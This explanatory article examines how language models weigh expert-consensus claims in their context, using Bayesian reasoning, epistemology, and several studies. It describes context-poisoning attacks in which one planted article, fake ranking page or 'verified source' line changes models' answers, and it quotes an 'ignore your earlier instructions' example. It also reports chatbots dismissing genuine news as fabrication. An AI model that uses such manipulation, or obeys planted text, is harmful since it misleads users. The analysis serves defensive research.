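# How language models should weigh claims of expert consensus found in their context

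## What a consensus claim is and how it reaches a model

A *consensus claim* is a statement that experts, institutions or a majority agree on something, whether or not they do. Large language models, the programs behind products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn to produce text from an enormous body of writing, but they often answer questions using text that someone has just supplied, such as a web page, a report or a colleague's email. That text may contain a consensus claim. The claim can be good evidence, weak evidence or a fabrication, and a model that gives it too much or too little weight will answer some questions wrongly.

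In a well-known case from May 2024, Google's AI Overview told users who asked how many rocks a person should eat to have at least one small rock a day. Google had just begun showing everyone in the US these Overviews, which are answers written by a language model and placed above the ordinary search results. The source was *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021), a page on the site of ResFrac, a geological software company. The page reposted a joke from the satirical newspaper The Onion, in which geologists at UC Berkeley recommend a daily serving of pebbles or gravel. ResFrac had posted it because the photograph showed one of the company's advisers. In *AI Overviews*, a public explanation of the episode, Google blamed a "data void", meaning that hardly anyone had written seriously on the question, so the search found little besides the joke. Without a page to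 work from, a model would almost certainly have answered that people should not eat any rocks.

### Context, stored knowledge and retrieval

That "none" would have come from the model's *stored knowledge*, meaning what it can answer from training alone. Stored knowledge stops at the knowledge cutoff, the date when the training data ends. The *context* is all the text a model receives when it answers: standing instructions from whoever runs the product (the system message), the user's messages, documents, the outputs of tools such as a calculator or a search engine, and messages from other agents (models working on the same task). *Retrieval* adds documents to the context without changing the stored knowledge. Before the model answers, software uses the question to search the web or an archive and places the passages it finds beside the question.

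Researchers call a contradiction between the context and a model's stored knowledge a knowledge conflict. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) traces these conflicts to outdated training data, documents that contain errors, and deliberate misinformation. If the training data is out of date, the document is right and the model should change its answer, but it should keep its answer if the document is mistaken or dishonest. The prompt may not show which of these has happened.

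Whether a model needs to weigh a consensus claim also depends on the user's task. It does when the user wants to know what is true, or wants something done that depends on what is true. If the user asks for a summary of the ResFrac page, the summary should include what the page says about geologists and pebbles. More generally, *Task Matters* (2025) reports experiments in which the same passage helped on tasks that called for the passage and hurt performance on tasks that called for the model's own knowledge. Models kept using the passage even when the instructions told them not to.

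### What the claim asserts, who makes it and what backs it

Consensus claims differ first in how much they assert, and the differences decide what would count against them.

| Wording | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| "All experts agree" | No qualified person dissents | One qualified dissenter |
| "Most experts agree" | More than half of a group that the phrase leaves undefined | A count, once somebody has defined the group |
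| "Nine out of ten experts agree" | A proportion, and by implication a survey | The survey's real figures |
| "The health ministry recommends" | An institution has taken a position | The institution's own published position |
| "Most people think", "four of the five agents chose B" | A majority of those who took part | The poll, or the log of the agents' answers |

Even people who know the subject find the vaguer wordings hard to judge. *NewsBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems report the news, includes the claim that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit, and acknowledges that experts may reasonably disagree on whether the evidence supports "most". The bare plural on the rock page, "Geologists recommend", is vaguer still. It suggests that the profession as a whole agrees, but it would be literally true if only two geologists made the recommendation.

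A claim of expert consensus can come from the user, the system message, a document, a tool or another agent. The source is usually not one of the experts who supposedly agree. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave models yes/no questions with lines such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO", and in other versions replaced the experts with friends or other language models. The model has only the user's report of what the nine experts said. The user may not have asked them, the nine may not be experts, or they may have answered a slightly different question.

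The grammar of a claim often shows how many people it passed through before reaching the reader. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) classify ways of stating a belief. Three of their types concern its source: authority ("According to the World Factbook…"), hearsay ("I've heard that…") and the belief report ("My brother believes…"). They treat the certainty of the wording separately, so "might be" and "definitely" can go with any of the three. This distinction is useful because the "definitely" in "experts have definitely settled this" makes the claim sound more certain without showing that any more experts agree with it.

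Tools need particular care because a tool can work perfectly and still return a false statement. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) describes an agent that correctly states a museum's closing time, then runs a web search and finds a page that calls a different time "verified". The search worked, but it shows only that the page exists and contains those words, not that what the page says is true.

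A claim may come with no backing, a named source, a citation, or the evidence itself. *BAIT* (2026), a test of whether models can find the passages in news stories that bias a reader, makes a useful distinction between an expert's endorsement that accompanies evidence and one that replaces it. In one of its examples, a leading nutrition expert warns that a new formula could be devastating for children, and the reader learns nothing else, so has only her reputation to go on. In the contrasting example, the same expert reports a 12% increase in adverse outcomes among 4,200 people, from a published study that she led. A reader can look up that study, ask how its subjects were chosen, and dispute its findings.

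A citation belongs nearer the bottom of that range than it appears to. Luo and colleagues had a language model write up the same wrong answer in three styles: a short social media post under an invented doctor's name, an encyclopedia-style article with at least five citations, and a formal paper with at least eight references. In one item, a man has a stab wound to the chest and signs of blood collecting around his heart. The right step is to drain the sac around the heart, but the generated texts recommend draining the space around the lungs. The article lists the American College of Surgeons' trauma manual among its references, but until someone checks the manual, that reference is only another unverified claim in the article.

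### Instructions and statements

A document in the context can contain a request ("ignore your earlier instructions") or a statement ("experts agree that the museum closes at six"). Whether a model should obey a request depends on who has the authority to give orders. Developers train models to follow a ranking of sources, often called an instruction hierarchy, in which a retrieved web page has little or no authority. Whether a model should believe a statement depends on whether it is likely to be true. The ranking helps little with this, because a user who is entitled to give orders may still be wrong about the museum, while a web page may be right. Kumar and Chopra point out that an agent could refuse a document's request to override its instructions and still accept the document's false account of the facts. Some texts contain both a request and a statement. *Large Language Models and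 Augmented Democracy* (2026) includes test passages that say professors at two famous universities have agreed on a policy and insist that a group's consensus statement reflect their judgment. A model that disregards this demand must still decide whether the professors agreed and how much weight their agreement would deserve.

### Why neither simple rule works

If a model followed every consensus claim in its context, anyone who could get a sentence in front of it would control its answer, and getting a sentence there takes little effort. Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, published a page on his personal website that ranked the best hot dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself first, based on a contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, as he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, ChatGPT and Google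 were repeating the ranking. The trick does not always work. A Business Insider reporter tried to displace him with a rival page and failed. Germain thinks this was probably because several other pages had by then repeated his.

Controlled tests support this. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) studied systems that forecast share prices and political or sporting events from retrieved news. They added one invented news article, which contained no instructions to the model. Once in the context, it reversed 74% to 82% of the forecasts that had opposed it. Those articles reported invented events rather than invented agreement, but Kumar and Chopra found a similar effect with a bare line crediting a wrong answer to a "verified source". That line overturned 45% to 88% of correct answers in seven of eight models.

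The opposite rule, to trust stored knowledge and disregard the claim, fails most clearly for events after training. Hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January 2026, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied that it had not happened. Perplexity, an AI search product, suggested that any such reports probably came from misinformation. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) recounts this and reports that when researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the question on January 5, it searched the web and answered correctly. The model had very likely not been retrained in two days, so the correct answer came from the search results in its context.

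In that case the model had only the user's word against its stored knowledge. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried an early copy of Google's Gemini 3 with its search tool switched off by mistake, and the model kept stating that it was 2024. Karpathy added news articles, images and screenshots of search results to the context, but according to Storyboard18, the model called them fabrications and pointed to supposed signs of AI manipulation.

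A model often cannot tell from reading a passage whether it is genuine, so it cannot reliably believe the real documents and reject the fakes. Being equally suspicious of everything does almost as much harm as believing everything, because the model also rejects genuine documents. When Zhang and Stadie asked their models whether particular passages were fabricated, the models flagged the invented articles, but also nearly half of the genuine news. When the researchers combined the two strongest published defenses, the forecasting system discarded 39% of the real news it had retrieved.

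### Three questions and a way to combine the answers

It is better for a model to first ask whether the claimed consensus exists. The consensus on the rock page did not exist, because The Onion had made up the geologists.

Even a real consensus can be weak evidence, because people and programs can agree on a mistake. *JuryProbe* (2026) reports cases in which three language models, acting as fact-checkers without a reference, all accepted a false statement. One such statement was that the film *Pacific Rim* came out on July 14, 2013. All three models rejected it once they were given the reference, which listed the date as July 12.

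The effect of a consensus claim can also depend on what the model already knows. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) finds that when a model first commits to its trained answer and then receives a document that contradicts it, the outcome depends on how strongly and how often the model met the fact in training. Some dependence of this kind is reasonable, since a model should be more resistant to a claim that experts agree France's capital has moved than to a claim about last week's election.

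Probability theory offers a way to put the answers together. The *prior* is the probability given to an answer before the consensus claim is taken into account. *Odds* express the same thing as a ratio: a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a statement is true than if it is false, and it multiplies the odds:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio

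In a version of the museum example with made-up numbers, a model gives a 20% probability to a six o'clock closing and 80% to five o'clock. It then reads on a page that all the local guides agree on six. If such a page would turn up 60% of the time when the museum closes at six and 20% of the time when it closes at five, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. The odds of a six o'clock closing rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. Five o'clock is still the better answer, but a much less certain one. If the model had known nothing about this museum and started from even odds, the same page would have raised the probability of six o'clock to 75%.

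What the model already knows sets the prior, and the other two questions bear on the likelihood ratio. If an author would write "experts agree" whatever the facts were, the sentence is equally probable whether the claim is true or false, so the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Bajaj and Tiganj built their experiment this way. The reported group was right half the time, at random, so its answer carried no information across the experiment. A model that sees only one such prompt can't know this, so the experiment measures how much the word "experts" influences the model more than it shows bad reasoning.

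Real likelihood ratios are hard to find. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzes 214,646 claims that fact-checkers examined between January 2019 and April 2024. More than half of them appeal to authority, and 23.7% cite a reputable source to support something false or misleading. Such figures help estimate the ratio's denominator, which is how often false statements cite experts. The numerator would require the same count for true statements, which fact-checkers have little reason to collect because they pick claims that look doubtful.

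## How much a consensus claim should change an answer

The museum example assumed a likelihood ratio of 3. Working out the ratio for a claim such as "experts agree that this drug prevents migraines" takes two steps, because the experts may not agree, and may be wrong even if they do.

### From the consensus to the claim

Let H be the statement that the drug prevents migraines, C a real consensus among experts that it does, and A the assertion, somewhere in the context, that C exists. Suppose that A depends on H only through C. In other words, the drug's success makes the assertion more likely only because it makes experts more likely to agree. A journalist who knows what neurologists think, and knows nothing else about the drug, would fit this description. If the drug works, the probability of reading the assertion is

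P(A|H) = P(A|C) × P(C|H) + P(A|not C) × P(not C|H)

The first product is the chance that the experts agree and the journalist reports it. The second is the chance that they don't agree and the journalist writes that they do. If the drug doesn't work, the same reasoning gives

P(A|not H) = P(A|C) × P(C|not H) + P(A|not C) × P(not C|not H)

The likelihood ratio of the claim is P(A|H) divided by P(A|not H).

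Some made-up numbers show how much the second step matters. Suppose experts come to agree that a drug works 60% of the time if it does and 3% of the time if it doesn't. A model that has verified the consensus can use these figures directly, and the ratio is 0.6/0.03, or 20. A model that has only read the assertion also needs to know something about its source. Suppose that any source mentions the consensus half the time when there is one. When there isn't, a careful source asserts one anyway 2% of the time, and a careless source 30% of the time. The ratios are then

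careful source: (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.97) = 0.308/0.0344, or about 9

careless source: (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.03 + 0.3 × 0.97) = 0.42/0.306, or about 1.4

The table applies these ratios to three different priors.

| Probability of H beforehand | After a verified consensus | After a careful source's claim | After a careless source's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
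| 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.58 |

In the middle row, the careless source's claim should barely change the model's confidence in its answer, because it raises the probability that a consensus exists to only about 9%. The careful source's claim raises it to about 61%. Even then the drug probably doesn't work, so the model should keep its answer but be far less sure of it. An experiment that records only whether the answer changed would miss this drop in confidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), a study of how wording affects the probabilities that models give, notes that most earlier research on sources looked at which answer a model selects.

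### Which inputs matter and which are hard to know

If a source is more likely to assert a consensus that exists than one that doesn't, the ratio for its claim lies between 1 and the ratio for the consensus itself. Emphatic wording can't raise it above the ratio for the consensus. How often the source claims consensus doesn't matter either, provided that its true and false assertions change in proportion. The ratio for the claim depends instead on the source's rate of false assertions relative to true ones, which is 0.04 for the careful source and 0.6 for the careless one.

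The result is very sensitive to that rate when the rate is low. If the careful source invented a consensus 10% of the time instead of 2%, its ratio would fall from 9 to 3, and the result from 0.32 to 0.14. This is because consensus is rare. With a prior of 0.05, there is no consensus in about 94% of cases, and the source could invent one in any of them.

Expert error matters more when the source is careful. Suppose experts wrongly agreed that an ineffective drug worked 15% of the time instead of 3%. A verified consensus would then raise the probability that the drug works from 0.05 to 0.17 instead of 0.51, and the careful source's claim would raise it to 0.15 instead of 0.32. The probability after the careless source's claim would hardly change. Studying how reliable neurologists are is therefore of little use if the only evidence of their agreement comes from someone who would probably have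 claimed it whether or not they agreed.

These inputs are all hard to estimate. Finding out how often experts agree on false statements would require a list of past consensuses and a way of knowing which were mistaken. The answer would also differ between fields such as astronomy and nutrition. The chance of a consensus on a true statement depends on how many people have studied the question, so it is low for new or obscure questions. The rate of false assertions depends on who wrote the text and why.

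The assumption that A depends on H only through C can also fail. A journalist who has seen the trial results may write "experts agree" partly because the drug works, which makes the claim stronger evidence than the formula implies. The claim can also be weaker evidence than the formula implies, because people have more reason to invent a consensus when they have nothing better to offer. If the careless source invented one 40% of the time for drugs that don't work and 10% of the time for drugs that do, the ratio would be 0.34/0.403, or about 0.84, so its claim would be slight evidence against the drug.

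These inputs are too uncertain to expect a model to arrive at 0.32 rather than 0.25, but it can be expected to move in the right direction, and much further for a careful source than for a careless one. Models may not manage even this. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that language models generally violate Bayes' rule, the rule used here to update the odds, when they revise beliefs in context. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models update more coherently, though it tested only models that had not been trained further after learning to predict text. Models may also have particular difficulty with intermediate probabilities, which include several of the right answers in the table. *Hearsay or Fact?* cites a comparison with human judgments, ProbCOPA, in which reasoning models rarely gave mid-range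 values and leaned toward the two ends of the scale.

In one prompt, *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to treat its previous answer as its prior and to update significantly for highly reliable sources, moderately for moderately reliable ones and minimally for the rest. This is sensible when the source makes the claim directly. When a user reports what nine experts said, the instruction doesn't specify whose reliability the model should consider, and a model that considers only the experts' reliability fails to account for how reliable the user's report is. *BASIL* (2025) separately checks whether a model's final probability follows from the prior that the model itself stated.

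### What the model already knows

Unlike the reader in most textbook examples, a language model may have already learned the consensus. Its training data includes textbooks, encyclopedias and news reports that describe what experts think, and its answer partly reflects these sources. When such a model reads that doctors agree smoking causes lung cancer, it gets almost no new information about lung cancer.

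The formula gives the same result if every probability in it takes account of what the model knows. Once the model knows that C exists, P(C|H) and P(C|not H) are both 1, so both lines of the calculation reduce to P(A|C) and the ratio is 1. Suppose a model would have given H a probability of 0.05 without any expert opinion, and learning of the consensus in training raised this to 0.51. If it then reads about the same consensus and multiplies the odds by 20 again, it reaches 0.95 without any new evidence. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) describes a similar mistake with reports that share a source.

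The mistake is hard for a model to avoid because it has no record of which documents produced its probability for H. One remedy is to ask the model separately whether it knows of a consensus on the question. If it does, and the claim matches that consensus, the claim should change the model's probability very little.

A model can also count the claim twice if the claim influences what it reports as its prior. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) shows how strong that influence can be. It tested Qwen and Llama models on questions they answered correctly on their own, but gave them a context that supported a wrong answer. Although the models were allowed to use their own knowledge, Qwen was right only 8.2% of the time and Llama 12.0%. The paper's proposed method therefore has the model write what it knows as separate notes before it answers. The model does this six times, once choosing its most probable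 words and five times with some randomness. A fact it knows should appear every time and a guess only sometimes, so the number of appearances helps show how much weight a note deserves.

A model's lack of any memory of a claimed consensus can also be evidence against the claim. Suppose a web page states that astronomers have agreed since the 1990s that Mars has a bright ring. If they had, the model's training data would almost certainly have included many mentions of it. Having no memory of such an agreement is therefore evidence that it doesn't exist, in addition to whatever the model learned about Mars.

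In the worked example, suppose the question is so well known that the model would have encountered any real consensus 95% of the time, and it has encountered none. The chance of a consensus falls from 0.6 to about 0.07 if H is true, and from 0.03 to about 0.0015 if H is false. The careful source's ratio drops from 9 to about 2.6. With the model's prior still at 0.05, the source's claim now raises the probability of H to 0.12 instead of 0.32. The source is as careful as before, but the model has good reason to think this claim is one of the source's rare mistakes.

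For a specialist question, a model's unfamiliarity with a claimed consensus is very weak evidence against it. Its training data may not include even a long-settled consensus among parchment conservators about a particular adhesive. If the chance of having encountered such a consensus is only 10%, the careful source's ratio stays at about 9. The model's own view of the adhesive is also likely to be weak, so its prior should be closer to even and the claim should often decide the answer. The model should therefore estimate how well its training covers a subject before treating unfamiliarity as a reason for doubt.

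Events after the end of training are the extreme case, since the model could not have learned a consensus that formed later. The chatbots that denied Maduro's capture treated their lack of any memory of it as evidence that it hadn't happened, but they would have had no memory of it either way. To avoid this mistake, a model needs a fairly accurate estimate of the current date, which Karpathy's copy of Gemini 3 lacked.

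An older consensus still counts when the claimed one is too recent for the model to have learned about it. If a model reads that cardiologists reversed their advice last month, its prior should reflect what it learned about the earlier advice, and that prior should be stronger if this kind of advice rarely changes. A dishonest author can exploit the model's lack of recent knowledge by dating an invented consensus to last month. The model wouldn't know about a real consensus that recent either, so it has to rely on the reliability of the source or on a search.

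### Whether an authority's view replaces other reasons

So far we have treated the claim as one piece of evidence to combine with everything else. Some philosophers think experts should be treated differently. Linda Zagzebski holds that when someone is an authority for me on a question, their belief replaces my own reasons. In *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, Zagzebski (2014) says I should treat a person this way if I judge, after careful reflection, that I am more likely to reach the truth by believing what they believe than by working it out myself. She calls this replacement *pre-emption*, a term she takes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. The authority need not be a person, and she gives satellite navigation as an example. In *Trust in Others and Self-Trust*, Zagzebski (2017) explains that the replacement covers only the questions on which the other person is an authority,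 and my own reasons can still support other beliefs.

Her main argument, also from Raz, concerns track records. Suppose a patient is wrong about medical questions more often than his doctor, and he gives her opinion extra weight but still makes up his own mind. He is wrong only as often as she is when he agrees with her, but at his own higher rate when he overrules her, so he would do better to follow her every time. Zagzebski supports this with an experiment in which a light flashes green 75% of the time and the subject must predict the next color. Rats always choose green and are right 75% of the time. People choose green about 75% of the time, so they are right only about 62.5% of the time.

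In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey (2018) replies that an expert should be treated as an advisor, whose testimony is always weighed with the other evidence. She points out that the people in the experiment could match the rats without discarding any reasons, by giving the 75% figure so much weight that it always won. They could also do better than if they always deferred. A patient who follows his doctor except when he knows she is wrong will make fewer mistakes than one who always follows her, and he can do this only if he keeps using his own knowledge.

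Lackey also considers an authority who says something outrageous, such as a trusted pastor who teaches that women are morally inferior to men. If the pastor's word has replaced everything the believer knew about men and women, the believer has no grounds left for rejecting the teaching. Zagzebski responds with the example of a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour. A patient would trust her belief that this is too many more than her belief that the doctor is a good guide, so she would stop treating him as an authority. Lackey objects that the patient is still weighing the doctor's word against her own beliefs. She adds that pre-emption gives no guidance when two authorities contradict each other.

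A difficulty for Lackey's own view is that a layperson who asks a forensic scientist about gunshot residue may not understand the evidence at all, and so may be unable to weigh anything. Lackey answers that this person can still have evidence about the scientist's reliability. If that is almost the only evidence he has, it will determine what he believes, and he will still have weighed his evidence even though he defers completely.

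Thomas Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* offers what seems to be a better argument for replacement. It starts from the fact that an expert has usually considered the layperson's evidence already. A pupil who learns from Einstein's work that simultaneity is not absolute shouldn't become less confident because everyday experience suggests otherwise. Einstein knew about that experience, so she would be counting it twice and moving away from the judgment of someone who has weighed it better than she can. Grundmann compares this with learning that a red light is shining on some objects. Their red appearance, however vivid, then stops being evidence of their color.

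He also answers the outrageous cases. He thinks Zagzebski's patient cheats by rejecting the doctor based on medical beliefs that the doctor's authority had supposedly replaced. On his view, a layperson may reject an expert only on grounds from outside the expert's specialty, such as logic, another discipline, or the number of other experts who disagree. Laypeople will still have to accept some outrageous statements under this rule, and he argues that they should. For example, if a rope fits tightly around the equator and someone lengthens it by 12 meters, it can stand about 1.9 meters off the ground all the way around. Most people would guess the gap is close to zero. A layperson who followed experts except when they said something highly doubtful would get this wrong.

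A model can replace its own probability with the experts', or it can treat their agreement as evidence and update its prior. Suppose H has a prior of 0.05, and experts who have weighed everything the model knows are 95% sure that H is true. Replacing the prior gives 0.95, while multiplying its odds by the ratio of 20 gives a probability of 0.51. But that ratio assumes that experts agree on 3% of false statements of any kind. If they have already examined the facts that make H look improbable, and still agree, a mistake should be much rarer. Getting from 0.05 to 0.95 takes a ratio of 361, which means that they would agree on only about 1 in 600 false statements like H. If they are that reliable, updating correctly also gives 0.95. If their mistakes have a cause that further study of the facts doesn't remove, such as a shared financial interest, the 3% may be right, and so may 0.51.

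Weighing is the better policy for a consensus claim in a model's context, and Grundmann's own conditions for pre-emption support this. He writes that pre-emption applies only if there is no reason to believe that the layperson has relevant evidence the expert lacks, that the expert relied on grounds outside the specialty, or that the same evidence permits more than one rational conclusion. He also accepts that second- or third-hand evidence of someone's expertise may replace a layperson's reasons only in part. A model that reads "experts agree" usually has that kind of evidence. When the experts studied the drug, they did not take into account what the model knows about whether the consensus exists, so their judgment can't replace that knowledge.

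His argument is stronger once the model has verified the consensus. If the model's remaining doubts come from an introductory textbook, it should defer almost completely, because the experts already know what the textbook says. It should still be able to give reasons. *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) argues that pre-emption gives especially bad results when the layperson and the authority already agree, perhaps for the same reasons. For example, a model that can explain why smoking causes cancer gains nothing by replacing that explanation with the fact that doctors believe smoking causes cancer.

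An expert may also abuse a layperson's trust. *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* raises this objection to several versions of pre-emption, and Hexsel replies that a more limited version doesn't leave laypeople vulnerable to such experts. The risk is more immediate for a model, because an attacker can write as if experts agreed with him without being an expert himself.

### Goldman's tests for choosing between experts

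To weigh a consensus claim, a model still needs some way to tell a good source from a bad one. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice with no reliable opinion of his own can choose between two supposed experts who disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, their interests and biases, their credentials, their track records, and the agreement of other experts.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes assessing an issue for oneself from assessing the reliability of the people who testify about it. It notes that Goldman chose the second because experts have too great an advantage over novices on the first. Unlike the novice, a model often knows enough to attempt both, but it usually has only somebody's report of the experts, so it must also assess the reliability of the person reporting.

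*Arguments.* Goldman thinks a novice can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, because most of its premises depend on specialist knowledge. The novice may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, which is some evidence of greater expertise. Goldman warns against judging by speed and polish, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. A capable model can check many of the technical premises itself, so the direct test is more useful to it than to a novice. The model should give almost no weight to polish, because a language model can turn any false answer into a convincing article, as Luo and colleagues did with the stab wound. The direct test can't be applied to a bare statement that experts agree, because the statement contains no argument.

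Goldman says that when only one of two experts has a reason to mislead, a novice should trust the other more. He cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Because company-sponsored reports so rarely reach unfavorable conclusions, one more that doesn't is weak evidence for the drug. This is probably the easiest test for a model to apply, since the context often shows who published a page. Germain's ranking of hot dog eaters put its own author first, which should have been enough reason for a model to look for another source. The test works less well when a whole field has the same bias, because neither expert in a dispute then looks worse than the other. Goldman mentions research communities that habitually exaggerate their evidence to attract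 funding.

A credential, such as a degree or professional license, is a judgment by other experts that someone has mastered the subject. A model with a search tool can look up a named person or institution, but it can't look up the "9 domain experts" in Bajaj and Tiganj's prompts because they are unnamed.

Goldman considers an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence a novice can have. He points out that people who can't answer a field's questions themselves can often check an expert's answers later. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Similarly, a person who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether it is running again. Experts who have proved themselves can then vouch for others and for the people they have trained.

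A model reading an unfamiliar web page in a single conversation has no record of the source's accuracy, much as Goldman's juror can't leave the courtroom to investigate the witnesses. But the system's developers can check a source's past statements about what experts think and count how many were false. That count would help estimate the rate of false assertions, which strongly affected the result in the worked example. It would need updating, because a reliable site can change hands.

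The last test, agreement among experts, is the one a model would naturally apply to a consensus claim. Goldman analyzes it with the same likelihood ratio as above and concludes that a larger group doesn't automatically deserve more trust. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary biologists, he would not advise a novice to believe the creationists. The weight that numbers deserve depends on how reliable the members of each group are and how independently they formed their opinions.

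## Telling independent agreement from repetition

Nine experts who each examined the evidence and reached the same conclusion provide much stronger evidence than one expert whose opinion eight others repeat. The phrase "nine experts agree" fits both cases. If the experts' errors are independent, a model can multiply the odds by each expert's likelihood ratio, so nine experts with a ratio of 3 each would multiply the odds by 3⁹, or 19,683. If eight of them only repeat the ninth, the model should multiply the odds by 3. Most real groups fall between these two cases, because their members read the same studies, trained in the same departments or use the same data.

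### What correlated reports are worth

The correlation between two experts' errors, written ρ, is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Shao and colleagues quote a formula that Clemen and Winkler published in 1985. If every pair of reports has the same correlation, k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, nine experts are worth 9/5, or 1.8, and together they multiply the odds by 3^1.8, or about 7. A thousand such experts would still be worth less than 2, because the value can't exceed 1/ρ however large the group becomes. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces nine experts to the worth of five.

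*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows where this ceiling comes from. Suppose several analysts estimate a company's revenue from the same set of accounts. Each estimate contains the shared error in the accounts, with variance σ², and the analyst's own reading error, with variance ν². The correlation between two estimates is then σ²/(σ² + ν²), and the average of m estimates has an error variance of σ² + ν²/m. Adding analysts shrinks the second term toward zero but leaves the first unchanged. Getting below σ² requires other evidence, such as the company's bank records.

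The formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution. For yes/no reports it is an approximation.

### Leaders and followers

Goldman considers the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once we know that the guru accepts a claim, his followers are certain to accept it whether it is true or false. The likelihood ratio for each follower is therefore 1, and their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. In Goldman's view, followers who aren't fully independent can still add some evidence if they are more likely to agree with their leader when he is right than when he is wrong. For example, a follower who agrees 95% of the time when the leader is right and 80% of the time when he is wrong contributes a likelihood ratio of about 1.2.

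In *When Experts Disagree* (2006), the philosopher David Coady replies that if a follower is good at recognizing experts, her choice of leader is evidence that he is reliable, even if she then repeats everything he says. Lackey replies in *Disagreement and Belief Dependence* (2013) that followers' agreement should count if they keep checking whether the leader deserves their trust and stay alert to contrary evidence, even though they got the belief from him.

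Both replies fit Goldman's calculation, since they describe followers who are more likely to accept the claim if it is true. They show that relying on one authority often leaves the correlation a little below 1. A newspaper that automatically prints every agency story adds no evidence beyond the agency's report, but one whose editors chose a careful agency and would drop a doubtful story adds a little.

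People tend to give repetition far more weight than this. *The Illusion of Consensus* (Yousif, Aboody and Keil, 2019) reports four experiments comparing a true consensus, in which the agreeing sources drew on independent primary sources, with a false one that came from a single primary source. Participants were equally confident in both, even right after saying that the true consensus was more believable. Coady's argument might justify some extra confidence when several writers rely on the same source, but it can't justify treating that source as several. Zhang, Jiang and Lu found a similar gap in language models between recognizing where evidence comes from and using that information.

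### A test with an exact answer

Shao and colleagues built a test in which the right probability is known. Two sources each issue three reports on whether a hidden claim is true, and each report has a 65% chance of being right. The researchers varied how strongly errors are correlated among reports from the same source. At zero dependence, the reports err independently even though they share a source label, while at full dependence all three are identical. The prompt gives the model the prior, the probabilities and the source of each report, which is enough to calculate the correct answer.

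A single report multiplies the odds by 0.65/0.35, or about 1.86. The table shows how much evidence three agreeing reports from one source provide, how confident they should make a model that starts from even odds, and how much weight Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them.

| Dependence | Worth in independent reports | Probability from even odds | Weight that Haiku 5.5 gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.86 | 3.9 |
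| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.69 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 | 2.9 |

Each further report adds less than the one before. At a dependence of 0.3, the second report adds about half as much as an independent one, and the third adds less than a fifth as much. Clemen and Winkler's formula gives 1.88 and 1.36 for the middle rows, so it slightly overstates the value of yes/no reports like these.

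A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. In this experiment, the instruction was to use only the earliest report from each source, treat it as 65% reliable and ignore the others. Without this instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each gave a probability within 0.001 of the correct one in at least 2,974 of 2,976 cases. Both models followed the instruction exactly when given it, which made them less accurate whenever the ignored reports contained information of their own. For example, if all six reports agree and their errors are independent, the correct probability starting from even odds is 0.98, but a model that uses one report per source arrives at 0.78. Across all cases with independent errors, the instruction raised the two models' mean squared error from almost zero to 0.044. When the reports were fully dependent, the instruction did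 not reduce their accuracy, because the ignored reports were copies.

Haiku 5.5 gave the agreeing reports too much weight at every level of dependence, most of all when they were copies. The instruction helped only when this overcounting did more harm than the loss of information. When errors were independent, the instruction increased Haiku's mean squared error by 0.0295. It still did slight harm at a dependence of 0.3, helped at 0.6, and reduced the error by 0.0302 at full dependence. GPT-6 Luna had the opposite problem and stayed too close to the prior. The instruction reduced its error by 0.014 when errors were independent, even though Luna's answer matched the rule in only 165 of 744 cases.

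Developers should therefore test such an instruction on the model that will receive it. A milder note was safer. It told the model that copies and rewordings add nothing, that other reports from the same source may add something, and that it should avoid counting too much or too little. The note never increased the error by more than 0.0002 across the four models and four levels of dependence.

Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in all 998 cases when the prompt stated the numbers, but in only 319 and 435 cases, respectively, when the researchers described the dependence only in words. Some of that drop was unavoidable, since a verbal description doesn't determine an exact probability, but real web pages rarely describe the dependence even in words.

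### Repetition, names and layout

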